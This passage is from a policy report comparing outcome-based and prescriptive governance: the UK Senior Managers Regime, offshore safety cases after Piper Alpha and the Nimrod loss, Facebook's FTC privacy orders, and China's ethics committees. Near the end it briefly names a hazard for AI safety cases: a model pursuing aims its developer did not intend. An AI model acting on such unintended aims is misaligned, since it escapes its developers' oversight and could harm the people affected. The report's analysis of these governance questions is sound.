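Banks can reorganise relatively easily under this regime. If a bank merges two divisions, it redraws the map and reallocates the responsibilities, without any change to the law. A vacancy like SVB's would also have been harder to leave open. When a senior manager is unexpectedly away, a UK bank can have someone without regulatory approval cover the role for up to 12 weeks, whereas SVB's gap lasted almost three times as long. After 12 weeks the bank needs an approved person, and even before then somebody must hold the departed manager's responsibilities.

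The regime also encourages box-ticking. Although the burden of proof is on the regulator, a manager who might one day face a case has a strong reason to keep a file of the steps they took. Some files will record real questions and answers, while others will contain emails that the manager wrote mainly for the file. Still, the incentive is better directed than under Regulation YY, because the person who would suffer for an arrangement that exists only on paper also has the authority to fix it.

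### Evidence and enforcement in the UK

The PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, using surveys and interviews. Around 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms were answering their own regulator and giving impressions of behaviour that nobody had measured. There was also no comparison group, since the regime covered every UK bank from the same day, regardless of size. Economists therefore cannot compare banks above and below a size threshold, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did for the American mandate, where the evidence is better but the result more disappointing.

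There have been few public enforcement cases. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's complaint. The case was about his own conduct, not how he ran part of the bank.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps as chief information officer of TSB, a British bank. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts afterwards. Regulators fined the bank itself £48.65 million in 2022. The PRA found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that TSB's main supplier was ready to run the new system. TSB had a process for checking this, but Abarca had settled for too little assurance, a failure that an organisation chart would not show.

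The PRA took five years to get from the failed migration to the fine, even though it had a very public failure to investigate. It relied on its conduct rules for senior managers, which contain their own requirement to take reasonable steps, rather than on the statutory duty of responsibility.

Supporters of the regime can argue that there have been few cases because it works mainly by making managers careful. Critics can reply that managers will stop fearing penalties that regulators do not impose, and that a fine of £81,620 is modest for a senior banker. The number of cases does not show who is right, because few cases could mean either that the regime deters misconduct or that it is too rarely enforced to do so. Regulators also use the regime in less visible ways, such as questioning candidates before approving them and knowing whom to contact when something looks wrong. The latter may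 be its most practical benefit for a supervisor. At SVB the examiners addressed their findings to the board, whereas a UK supervisor can ask one named person why the risk function is not working.

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators published proposals that aimed to halve the regime's burden on firms. The Treasury suggested requiring advance approval for fewer roles. It also suggested removing from statute the separate rules under which firms certify more junior staff, so that regulators could replace them with simpler ones. The regulators planned to finalise their own first set of changes in 2026.

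Two of those changes affect how the regime copes with reorganisation. Under the first, a firm covering for an absent senior manager would have to apply for approval of a replacement within 12 weeks, whereas the existing rule requires it to have the approval by then. The second would let firms report changes to their statements of responsibilities in periodic batches, up to six months later, instead of after each change. Both would reduce firms' paperwork, but the regulators' copy of the statements could be months out of date when they may urgently need to know who is responsible for what.

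## How offshore oil operators justify their own safety arrangements

British offshore oil regulation leaves even more to the company than the Senior Managers Regime does. An operator chooses its own safety arrangements, but must write a safety case for each installation showing, among other things, that its management system is adequate. The operator cannot start production until the regulator accepts the safety case. These rules date from the early 1990s, so there is a long record of how an outcome-based governance requirement works in practice.

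### What went wrong on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in November 1990. He concluded that the night shift had tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance, not knowing that someone had removed one of its safety valves. Condensate, a flammable liquid, leaked past the plate covering the gap and exploded.

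Occidental had a permit-to-work system to prevent this. Nobody could start a job without a written permit, so that one crew would not interfere with another's work. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, says managers heard of no problems with the system and assumed it was working. But it had broken down in an earlier accident, for which a court fined Occidental, as the energy secretary, John Wakeham, confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

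Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen found that they had missed obvious deficiencies and that their inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, said that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, so they were probably counting different groups of staff. Cullen agreed that the department had too few staff, but doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety.

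He also complained that many of the rules imposed solutions instead of objectives, and that technology had overtaken some of them. Even the official guidance discouraged alternatives. He thought companies might put compliance ahead of wider safety and leave good new ideas unused. But he still wanted some detailed rules, and his recommendations included lifeboat places for 150 per cent of the crew and a smoke hood lasting at least ten minutes for everyone on board.

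Cullen's main proposal was that operators should have to present a safety case to a single regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already oversaw large industrial plants on land. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

### What the operator must show

The first safety case regulations came into force in May 1993, and since the end of November 1995 it has been illegal to run an installation in British waters without an accepted case. The current version for most of the industry is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator's case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

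1. its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
2. it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system, using an auditor who is independent enough to be objective but who may be an employee;
3. it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
4. it has assessed how likely and how serious each of those accidents would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks.

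The first two items are governance requirements, and neither names a committee or an officer. The schedules to the 2015 regulations list subjects that the operator's documents must cover, such as roles and responsibilities, the management of change, and how directors make sure the company's accident prevention policy is working. An operator could give the job of stopping unsafe work to a safety department or to each platform's manager, if it can show that the arrangement works.

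HSE has narrowed this freedom a little through guidance. Its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, lists elements that a description of a management system is unlikely to be accepted without. They include the selection of key personnel, control of change and "corporate acceptance of responsibility". An operator can still decide how to choose its key people, but its description has to cover the subject.

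### What the regulator accepts

The operator of a new production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting up. HSE's specialists read it and send written objections. By March 1995 they had sent 13 objections that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented it, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of these objections, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, another 40 per cent the analysis of hazards and risks, and only 15 per cent management systems. The management systems may have been in better shape, but it also seems likely that engineers find it easier to identify faults in equipment than in management.

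Under HSE's guidance for inspectors on an earlier version of the law, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, acceptance means that HSE has found a reasoned argument containing the required information. It "does not mean that the installation is safe", and to "demonstrate" something means to show it, not prove it. A case is deficient if, for example, the management system it describes is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law, or if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. HSE does not check at this stage whether the description is true.

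That check comes later, through inspection. Once HSE has accepted a case, the operator commits an offence if it does not follow the safety procedures described in it, so the state enforces many rules that the operator wrote itself. One defence is that following the procedures would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case.

The regulator can also order an operator to revise its safety case. If the revision isn't good enough, the regulator can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, drafted an agreement but never finalized it.

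### Independent verification

Each operator must also have a verifier, an independent and competent person or firm that examines safety-critical equipment. Equipment is safety-critical if its failure could contribute substantially to a major accident, or if its purpose is to prevent or limit one, and it can include software. The operator first lists the equipment and invites the verifier to comment. It then draws up a scheme of examination and testing with the verifier, or has the verifier draw one up. The verifier carries out the examinations and reports the findings, and the operator must act on them and record what it did. The operator must also record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the scheme.

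The operator selects the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The 2015 regulations therefore bar verifiers from examining anything they have been responsible for, and require them to be sufficiently independent of the management system in charge of it. The operator remains legally responsible for the scheme, and HSE's guidance lists a verifier's lack of competence or independence as grounds for enforcement against the operator.

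The important limitation for governance is that the verifier examines equipment, and no outsider has to verify the management system in the same way. The management system is audited, possibly by the company's own staff, and HSE's inspectors give it what attention they can. On Piper Alpha, the verifier would have checked the fire pumps, but only the auditor would have been assigned to check the permit-to-work system, whose failure helped cause the disaster.

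### When the platform or the company changes

An operator must revise its safety case when something material changes, and the revision takes effect only once the regulator has accepted it. For most changes, the operator must submit the revision at least three months in advance. According to official guidance quoted by the trade association OEUK, a change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. Management changes count if they are significant enough.

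Suppose an operator wants to close its onshore engineering department and hire a contractor instead. A law requiring a head of engineering might forbid this, or might allow it if the company kept one person with the right title. Under the safety case regime the operator may do it, but if the old case relied on that department, it has to explain what will replace it and then wait three months. The operator makes the first decision about whether a change is material, which OEUK acknowledges can be difficult. Three months would be a long wait for a company that reorganises twice a year, though it is tolerable for a platform that will stand for decades.

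Smaller changes can accumulate without any one being material, so the operator must also review the whole safety case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The regulator can order an extra review. One likely reason, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, is concern that the management system in use may not be the one described in the case.

### Whether the regime made platforms safer

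In the foreword to HSE's 2006 assessment principles, Taf Powell, the head of its Offshore Division, wrote that the management of offshore risk had improved substantially, that incident numbers had fallen, and that the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. He was describing his own division's work, and the fall in incidents alone doesn't show that the regulations contributed to it.

The 1995 evaluation is more informative because HSE tried to separate the causes and acknowledged that it largely could not. It compared the estimated risk before and after planned improvements on 13 installations whose safety cases contained suitable figures. Expected deaths across all 13, modelled from the operators' own figures, fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19, but some of the improvements had not yet been made. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and the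 other ten together contributed only about half a death a year.

HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Companies had begun making changes straight after the disaster, and other new laws required some of these changes, such as emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to the Cullen report. But the report had recommended the regulations, so some of those companies may have been preparing for a law they knew was coming.

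The law covered every installation in British waters, so there was also no comparison group. The absence of another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha is only weak evidence that the reform worked. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average without the reform, the chance of seeing none in the regime's first 30 years would still have been *e*^(−30/25), or about 30 per cent.

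The cost is clearer. Companies spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But over one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, which operators write themselves. This suggests that much of the workforce had not taken part in thinking through their company's hazards, which may be the main benefit of a safety case.

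### Neglected maintenance

A better test came a decade later with Key Programme 3 (KP3), an inspection campaign HSE ran between 2004 and 2007 to check whether operators were maintaining their safety-critical equipment. Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies. Teams of three, usually including two technical specialists, rated each topic red, amber or green, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*.

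Nearly 60 per cent of the installations fell short on the physical condition of their plant, according to Offshore Technology. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that inspectors also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. These installations needed accepted safety cases to operate legally.

Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, traced the decline to the 1990s, when low oil prices led companies to cut staff and then maintenance. Senior managers had much better information about revenue than about the risk of running with worn equipment. Many of their reports focused on ordinary workplace injuries and gave too little warning of a major accident. Mobile drilling rigs did better than other installations overall, but inspectors worried about their sprinkler systems and the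 doors and ventilation of their emergency refuges, all of which had been issues on Piper Alpha.

Powell also wrote that many companies designed their audits only to confirm that staff were following procedures, not to find out whether the procedures could be better. Many operators claimed in their safety cases to be better than average because of continuous improvement, but few had any formal arrangements for achieving it. Performance standards were often too vague for anyone to tell whether the equipment met them. Some operators told inspectors that their maintenance records proved that equipment was in good condition, but HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition* says that this is often untrue.

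KP3 suggests that a company may not stay careful when money is short, even after its good argument for safety has been accepted. It also shows that a capable regulator can find the problem before an explosion. HSE published the results, and a follow-up in 2009 found that the industry had made good progress. HSE had let operators choose their own structures for more than a decade, but Powell, the head of its offshore division, now recommended that they all have a strong engineering reporting line to the board. He did not try to make this compulsory.

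### Pollution plans in American factories

A study of US factories has the control group that offshore oil lacks. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to cut pollution. Each factory chose its own methods and goals. In 2007, the economist Lori Bennear used federal data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants that came under a planning law with changes at plants in states without one.

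The planning laws appear to have worked for a while. Plants subject to them cut their reported releases by around 30 per cent more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The difference lasted about six years and then faded.

The effect is large for laws that mostly did not make factories carry out their plans. It fits Coglianese and Lazer's model if most plans revealed savings the firms wanted anyway. A factory may find most of the cheap improvements in its first study, leaving little for later ones. Other explanations are that planning became routine, or that factories in other states caught up. The factories also report the data themselves, and they have to report a chemical only above certain amounts, so some of the decline may be pollution that no longer had to be reported.

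If the effect of a mandatory plan fades, someone needs to keep re-examining the safety case. The five-year reviews offshore are supposed to ensure this, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a year or two before the fire, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

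The Nimrod's safety case should have caught the fault. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. Haddon-Cave's explanation was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees at over £3 million.

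The people who wrote the document knew what conclusion it was supposed to reach, already believed it, and looked for material to support it. Nobody had to falsify anything. A developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily write about the eleventh the same way.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but changing how people write them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. He said they should be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and that the people who operate the equipment should write them, not consultants. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that looked only at process among the faults he had found. He also recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010.

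Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. In a later inquiry into a rail crash, Cullen himself said that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not "an end in themselves". Sceptics in the oil industry had made a similar complaint in 1995, saying that the regime had produced a mountain of paper. HSE replied that companies assess their hazards more carefully when they know that the regulator will probe the result. One manager told the researchers that the regulations had forced his company back to first principles.

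The reply is fairly convincing about the Nimrod, because the Ministry of Defence was in effect regulating itself and no outside body had to accept the safety case before the aircraft flew. It is less convincing about offshore oil, where an outside body did have to accept safety cases and some of the same problems still developed. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes offshore cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that few people on a platform could use, and a growing perception that operators treat the regulations as boxes to tick.

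Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants in the field, partly blame the regulator for the length of safety cases. Each case has to be self-contained and give each of HSE's specialists enough detail to assess one subject. It also has to cover lavatories and washbasins. The number of regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Thompson and Taylor would keep the regime, but they suggest writing a shorter version of each case for the workforce and moving much of the detail into databases.

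### What the regime depends on

The success of offshore safety cases depends partly on conditions that have little to do with the wording of the law, such as a regulator skilled enough to reject a bad argument. This was hard to arrange even in 1990, when Wakeham told Parliament that his department had raised inspectors' pay by 23 per cent but still struggled to compete with oil companies for recruits. Governments that want to assess frontier AI developers face the same competition, probably on worse terms, because there are fewer experts and the companies pay them very well. More funding can at least make recruitment easier.

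Engineers broadly know what can go wrong on an offshore platform. Gas leaks, wells blow out and structures fail, and a specialist who reads an operator's safety case can notice if one of these is missing. This is only partly true of AI. Some hazards, such as the theft of a model or its use in a cyberattack, are familiar enough to list and analyse. For others, particularly a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, researchers still disagree about how the failure would happen and what evidence would rule it out. A developer therefore can't convincingly show that it has identified every major hazard, and a regulator can't tell whether it has.

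Offshore oil also has frequent minor incidents to learn from. Cullen recommended a shared database of leaks, spills and ignitions, and HSE's *KP3 Review* records that HSE investigated every reported offshore oil or gas leak in 2000–01. Small failures are common and severe ones rare in both offshore oil and AI development. A small gas leak is an early stage of the same process that destroyed Piper Alpha, so a platform with fewer leaks is very probably less likely to explode. Nobody has shown that an AI model is less likely to cause a catastrophe if it makes fewer everyday mistakes.

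## Facebook's privacy orders of 2012 and 2019

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used both approaches with Facebook. In 2012 it ordered the company to run an effective privacy programme and let it decide most of how to organise it. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users, the FTC kept that requirement and also prescribed a detailed structure for the board, the executives and the outside assessor. Both orders are settlements with Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, rather than industry-wide laws.

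### The 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of misleading people about their privacy settings. Users could limit their profile to "Only Friends", but any app that one of those friends used could still read details such as their birthday, photos and marital status. The settlement, in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, required a "comprehensive privacy program". The programme had to be reasonably designed to address the privacy risks of Facebook's products and protect users' information, given the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

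The 2012 order prescribed a few steps. Facebook had to put at least one employee in charge of its privacy programme, identify foreseeable risks, test its controls and adjust the programme when the business changed. But it did not have to create a committee, and it could decide how senior the employee was and whom they reported to.

Facebook also had to have an independent professional, approved by the FTC, assess the programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only if the FTC asked for them. Each violation of the order could cost Facebook up to $16,000.

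One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement, partly because he doubted that it clearly covered deceptive practices by apps on Facebook's platform. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises about it.

### Why the assessments missed Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on Facebook users, including many who had never installed it but whose friends had. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), Facebook discovered in late 2015 that the developer had sold the data to Cambridge Analytica. The campaign group EPIC (2018) puts the number of people affected at 87 million. Yet the accountancy firm PwC assessed Facebook for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its privacy controls were operating with "sufficient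 effectiveness".

PwC has a partial defence, because the app collected the data before that period began and Facebook had since changed its rules to stop the practice. The previous assessment did cover the months when the app was collecting data. FTC staff wrote to Facebook about that assessment in June 2015, but mainly asked whether it covered companies that Facebook had bought.

Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, explained how such an assessment could find no problems. Her paper, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), found that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, had both chosen a form of audit called attestation. Managers write assertions about their own programme, and the assessor looks for evidence that the assertions are true. Facebook's programme had nine assertions and 61 supporting controls,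 according to its letter to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). Google's assessors checked seven points, such as whether Google had a written programme and employees working on it.

Gray quotes a security expert who compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar. She also points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually involve problems the company overlooked, so an assessment based on what managers assert will rarely find them. The FTC (2012) had led the public to expect more by calling the assessments "audits" in its reply to a comment on the settlement.

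This is box-ticking under an outcome-based requirement. The order required Facebook's privacy controls to be effective, and the assessor certified that they were, but used criteria Facebook had written. American meat inspectors had the same problem with hazard plans that the plants wrote themselves.

The first order also worked badly for acquisitions. It required Facebook to adjust its programme when its business changed, but PwC read the order as covering only Facebook's own programme. PwC's assessment therefore left out companies that Facebook had bought and still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. When the FTC asked PwC to verify how the assessment treated acquisitions, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, its client, which passed it on to the FTC.

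### What the second order added

In July 2019 the US government sued on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Facebook had misrepresented users' control over their data and had failed to maintain a reasonably designed privacy programme. The FTC therefore enforced the broad duty, but only seven years after imposing it and more than a year after the scandal broke. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains the new requirements.

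The table pairs each main addition with the weakness it seems to address. The pairing is partly inference, though Gray had proposed in 2018 that assessors report directly to the FTC and that boards take responsibility for assessments.

| Weakness of the 2012 order | Requirement in the second order |
|---|---|
| The board had no set role in privacy. | A privacy committee of independent directors must meet at least four times a year, and managers must brief it every quarter. |
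| The chief executive could replace whoever ran the programme. | The company can appoint compliance officers only with the committee's approval, and can remove them only if a majority of the committee agrees. |
| No executive was personally answerable for compliance. | The chief executive and the compliance officers must certify compliance every quarter and every year. |
| The assessor could rely on managers' assertions. | No finding may rest primarily on them, and the assessor must identify gaps and explain why its evidence is sufficient. |
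| The FTC had to ask for most assessments, and the assessor answered to the company. | The FTC must receive every assessment within ten days and can demand the assessor's documents. The assessor also meets the committee quarterly, partly without managers present. |
| Facebook had no duty to report misuse of data by app developers. | Facebook must report any confirmed case affecting 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. |

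The order also protects the committee from Mark Zuckerberg. Shareholders can remove a committee member for good-faith work on privacy only by a two-thirds vote, and Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes but less than two thirds. A separate committee of independent directors controls nominations to the board. The conditions that state officials placed on OpenAI in 2025 also rely on a board committee.

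One requirement closely resembles the release duty. Before launching any new or modified product, Facebook must review its privacy risks and record the decision. If the risk is material, the company must also write down which other safeguards it knew about and why it didn't use them. An assessor can then check whether those reasons are weak. However, the company still decides whether to launch, and neither the committee nor the assessor can veto that decision.

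The certifications are weaker than they sound. According to the FTC's announcement, anyone who signs a false one faces civil and criminal penalties. But the chief executive may rely solely on personal knowledge, signed statements from staff who run the programme, and reports of the quarter's main privacy reviews and incidents. A chief executive who asks few questions therefore has a fairly good defence. By contrast, investigators under the UK's Senior Managers Regime also consider what a manager ought to have known.

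Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement, and JD Supra reports disagreement over whether $5 billion was enough. Chopra also objected that the settlement did not change Facebook's business model or financial incentives. Slaughter would have preferred to take both the company and Zuckerberg to court.

Coglianese and Lazer's model makes Chopra's objection more precise. For a company that earns its money from personal data, the payoff *M* from heeding a privacy concern will often be negative, and a committee does not change that. The new structure can still make the company heed such concerns if it raises the expected penalty *P* for ignoring them, either by making violations easier to detect or by putting executives at personal risk.

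The 2019 order adds a prescribed structure to the outcome-based requirement in the 2012 order. Facebook must still maintain a programme that protects users' information, and the assessor must judge how effective it is, so the 2019 order is not a pure example of prescribed structure.

### The first assessment under the new structure

Facebook named three directors to the privacy committee in May 2020, less than a month after the judge approved the settlement. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that the committee had met nine times by the following July. The company also chose to rebuild its privacy programme from scratch.

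The consulting firm Protiviti replaced PwC as assessor and examined the programme's first six months, which ended in April 2021. Swift (2021) describes Protiviti's 230-page report in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that the programme needed "substantial additional work". Protiviti said it had not relied on managers' assertions.

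One of the main findings was that the company's central privacy department was not yet an effective enough independent check on the product teams. This may be partly because Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product and the designated compliance officer, reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg. A detailed list of required structures can still omit one that turns out to matter. The FTC had made Protti hard to dismiss, but had not stopped the company from placing him under an executive whose technology he was supposed to help check. Regulation YY would prevent a large American bank from doing this with its chief risk officer, because it requires a double reporting line.

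Protti (2021) publicly presented the findings as opportunities for improvement in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* and said the company had already identified many of them itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this summary is fair. Facebook and the FTC blacked out the specific gaps, and even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed, before releasing the report, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

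### The 2023 order to show cause

In May 2023 the FTC issued an order to show cause, a formal demand that Meta explain why the FTC should not tighten the 2020 order. The FTC preliminarily found that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2023), it argued that the most serious deficiencies and the number of gaps posed "substantial risks to the public". It also alleged that coding errors had led to violations of the rules protecting children's data.

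The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from data on under-18s and to restrict its use of facial recognition. It also wanted to bar Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider a veto over product launches, which the 2020 order did not do. All three sitting commissioners voted to issue the order to show cause, though Courthouse News reports that one, Alvaro Bedoya, expressed reservations.

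Meta replied that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2023). In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings and that the next assessment, in 2023, affirmed the programme's design. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also criticised the FTC for relying on an assessment of the programme's first six months when a newer one was due within weeks. Privacy groups argued in a joint letter published by EPIC that the 2020 order had been ineffective and that the assessor had described widespread violations.

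The underlying disagreement is about when gaps in the privacy programme amount to a violation of the order. The FTC had told the assessor to identify any gaps or weaknesses, and a competent assessor will find some in any large organisation. The order doesn't specify how many are acceptable, or how serious they must be before the programme as a whole violates it, so someone has to judge, as under the 2012 order. The FTC's use of the report may also discourage candour in future, since a company that expects its assessor's findings to be used as evidence against it has a reason to dispute their wording. Meta still selects the assessor, although the committee and the FTC must approve its choice.

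More than three years later, Meta and the FTC were still arguing about who had the power to decide on changes to the settlement. Meta asked Timothy Kelly, the judge who approved the settlement, to stop the FTC from changing it. Kelly ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the privacy order, which was only an exhibit to his judgment (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). In January 2025 the FTC decided that it could modify such orders. That May an appeals court revived Meta's challenge and sent it back to the lower court (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government asked that court to reject Meta's renewed request (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November a lawyer for Meta again told a federal judge that only his court could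 oversee the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

In September 2026 a New Mexico state jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other matters, including its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October the judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case was about what Meta told the public, so it is weak evidence about whether the privacy committee and the compliance officers did their jobs.

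### Comparing the two periods

Facebook's privacy assessments were less favorable after the FTC imposed the governance structure. In 2017 the assessor found the controls sufficiently effective, and in 2021 a different assessor found gaps and weaknesses. But the FTC had also changed the assessor's instructions, which could have made the results look worse even if the controls had stayed the same. The two opinions therefore cannot show whether users' privacy got better or worse.

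Any improvement after 2020 can't be credited to the new structure alone, because other things changed at about the same time. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, which could have made it more careful even under the old order by showing that ignoring a privacy problem could be very expensive. Journalists and politicians also began examining its handling of data far more closely, and the main data protection laws in the EU and California took effect in 2018 and 2020. The comparison also covers only Facebook, with no similar company that paid the fine but kept its old structure.

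The case gives better evidence about assurance. PwC's assessments relied on assertions written by Facebook's managers, while Protiviti had to gather its own evidence and look for faults. This is the most plausible reason Protiviti reported weaknesses that PwC did not, although Protiviti was also examining a newly built programme. The FTC could have changed the assessor's instructions without prescribing a committee or a compliance officer. An outcome-based order with a demanding assessor might have worked about as well, but the FTC never tried one on Facebook.

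The committee may still help by protecting the assessor. Under the 2012 order, an assessor who annoyed Facebook's managers risked losing a client. The 2019 order prevents managers from dismissing the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees. How much protection this gives depends on the directors' willingness to defend an unwelcome report, which nobody outside the company can observe.

The FTC's lawyers wrote the 2019 order to allow for some changes in the company. They defined the chief executive by duties as well as by name, and they included WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, in the privacy programme and its assessments. But they could not foresee every rule they would later want, and their attempt to add more has been in dispute since 2023. The broad duty in the 2012 order would have covered a new risk to teenagers without being rewritten, although the FTC would still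 have had to prove that Facebook's response was unreasonable.

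## China's required ethics committees for AI developers

Since December 2023, China has required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with the power to refuse projects. This applies whatever an organisation's record, whereas the FTC imposed a privacy committee on one company after a scandal. Rules written specifically for AI, adopted in March 2026, keep the Chinese requirement and allow outside centres to review projects for firms that lack a working committee.

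### Who needs a committee

Ten Chinese bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued trial measures on ethics review in September 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. They require ethics reviews of research on people or laboratory animals, and of other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

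An organisation must have a committee only if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the Measures don't define. An organisation without a committee must commission another organisation's committee to do any review it needs.

Local governments can add detail to the national rules. Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市科学技术局关于印发《重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引》的通知* (2024) lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review, which looks broader than the national wording.

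The main national requirements for a committee are these:

- It must have at least seven members, including a chair, who serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed.
- The members must include experts in the relevant technology, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation.
- The organisation must give it staff, office space and money, and take effective measures to ensure that it works independently.
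- It must write its own charter and rules on conflicts of interest.

A supervisor can check most of this from a membership list. But the Measures do not specify how many members must come from outside, who appoints them or whom the committee reports to. A committee of six employees and one professor sympathetic to the company might comply. Regulation YY is stricter because it requires large American banks to have an independent committee chair and specifies the reporting lines. The Chinese duty to ensure independence is outcome-based, like Regulation YY's rule on the risk officer's pay.

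### How a review works

A review under the 2023 Measures normally goes as follows:

1. The head of a project assesses its ethical risks, using a method written by the committee. If the project is in scope, they apply for a review and submit the project plan, the risk controls and an emergency plan.
2. The committee meets, with at least five members present. It considers whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits and, for AI, whether the algorithms and models are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.
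3. Within 30 days in most cases, it approves the project, asks for changes or refuses. At least two-thirds of the members present must support the decision.
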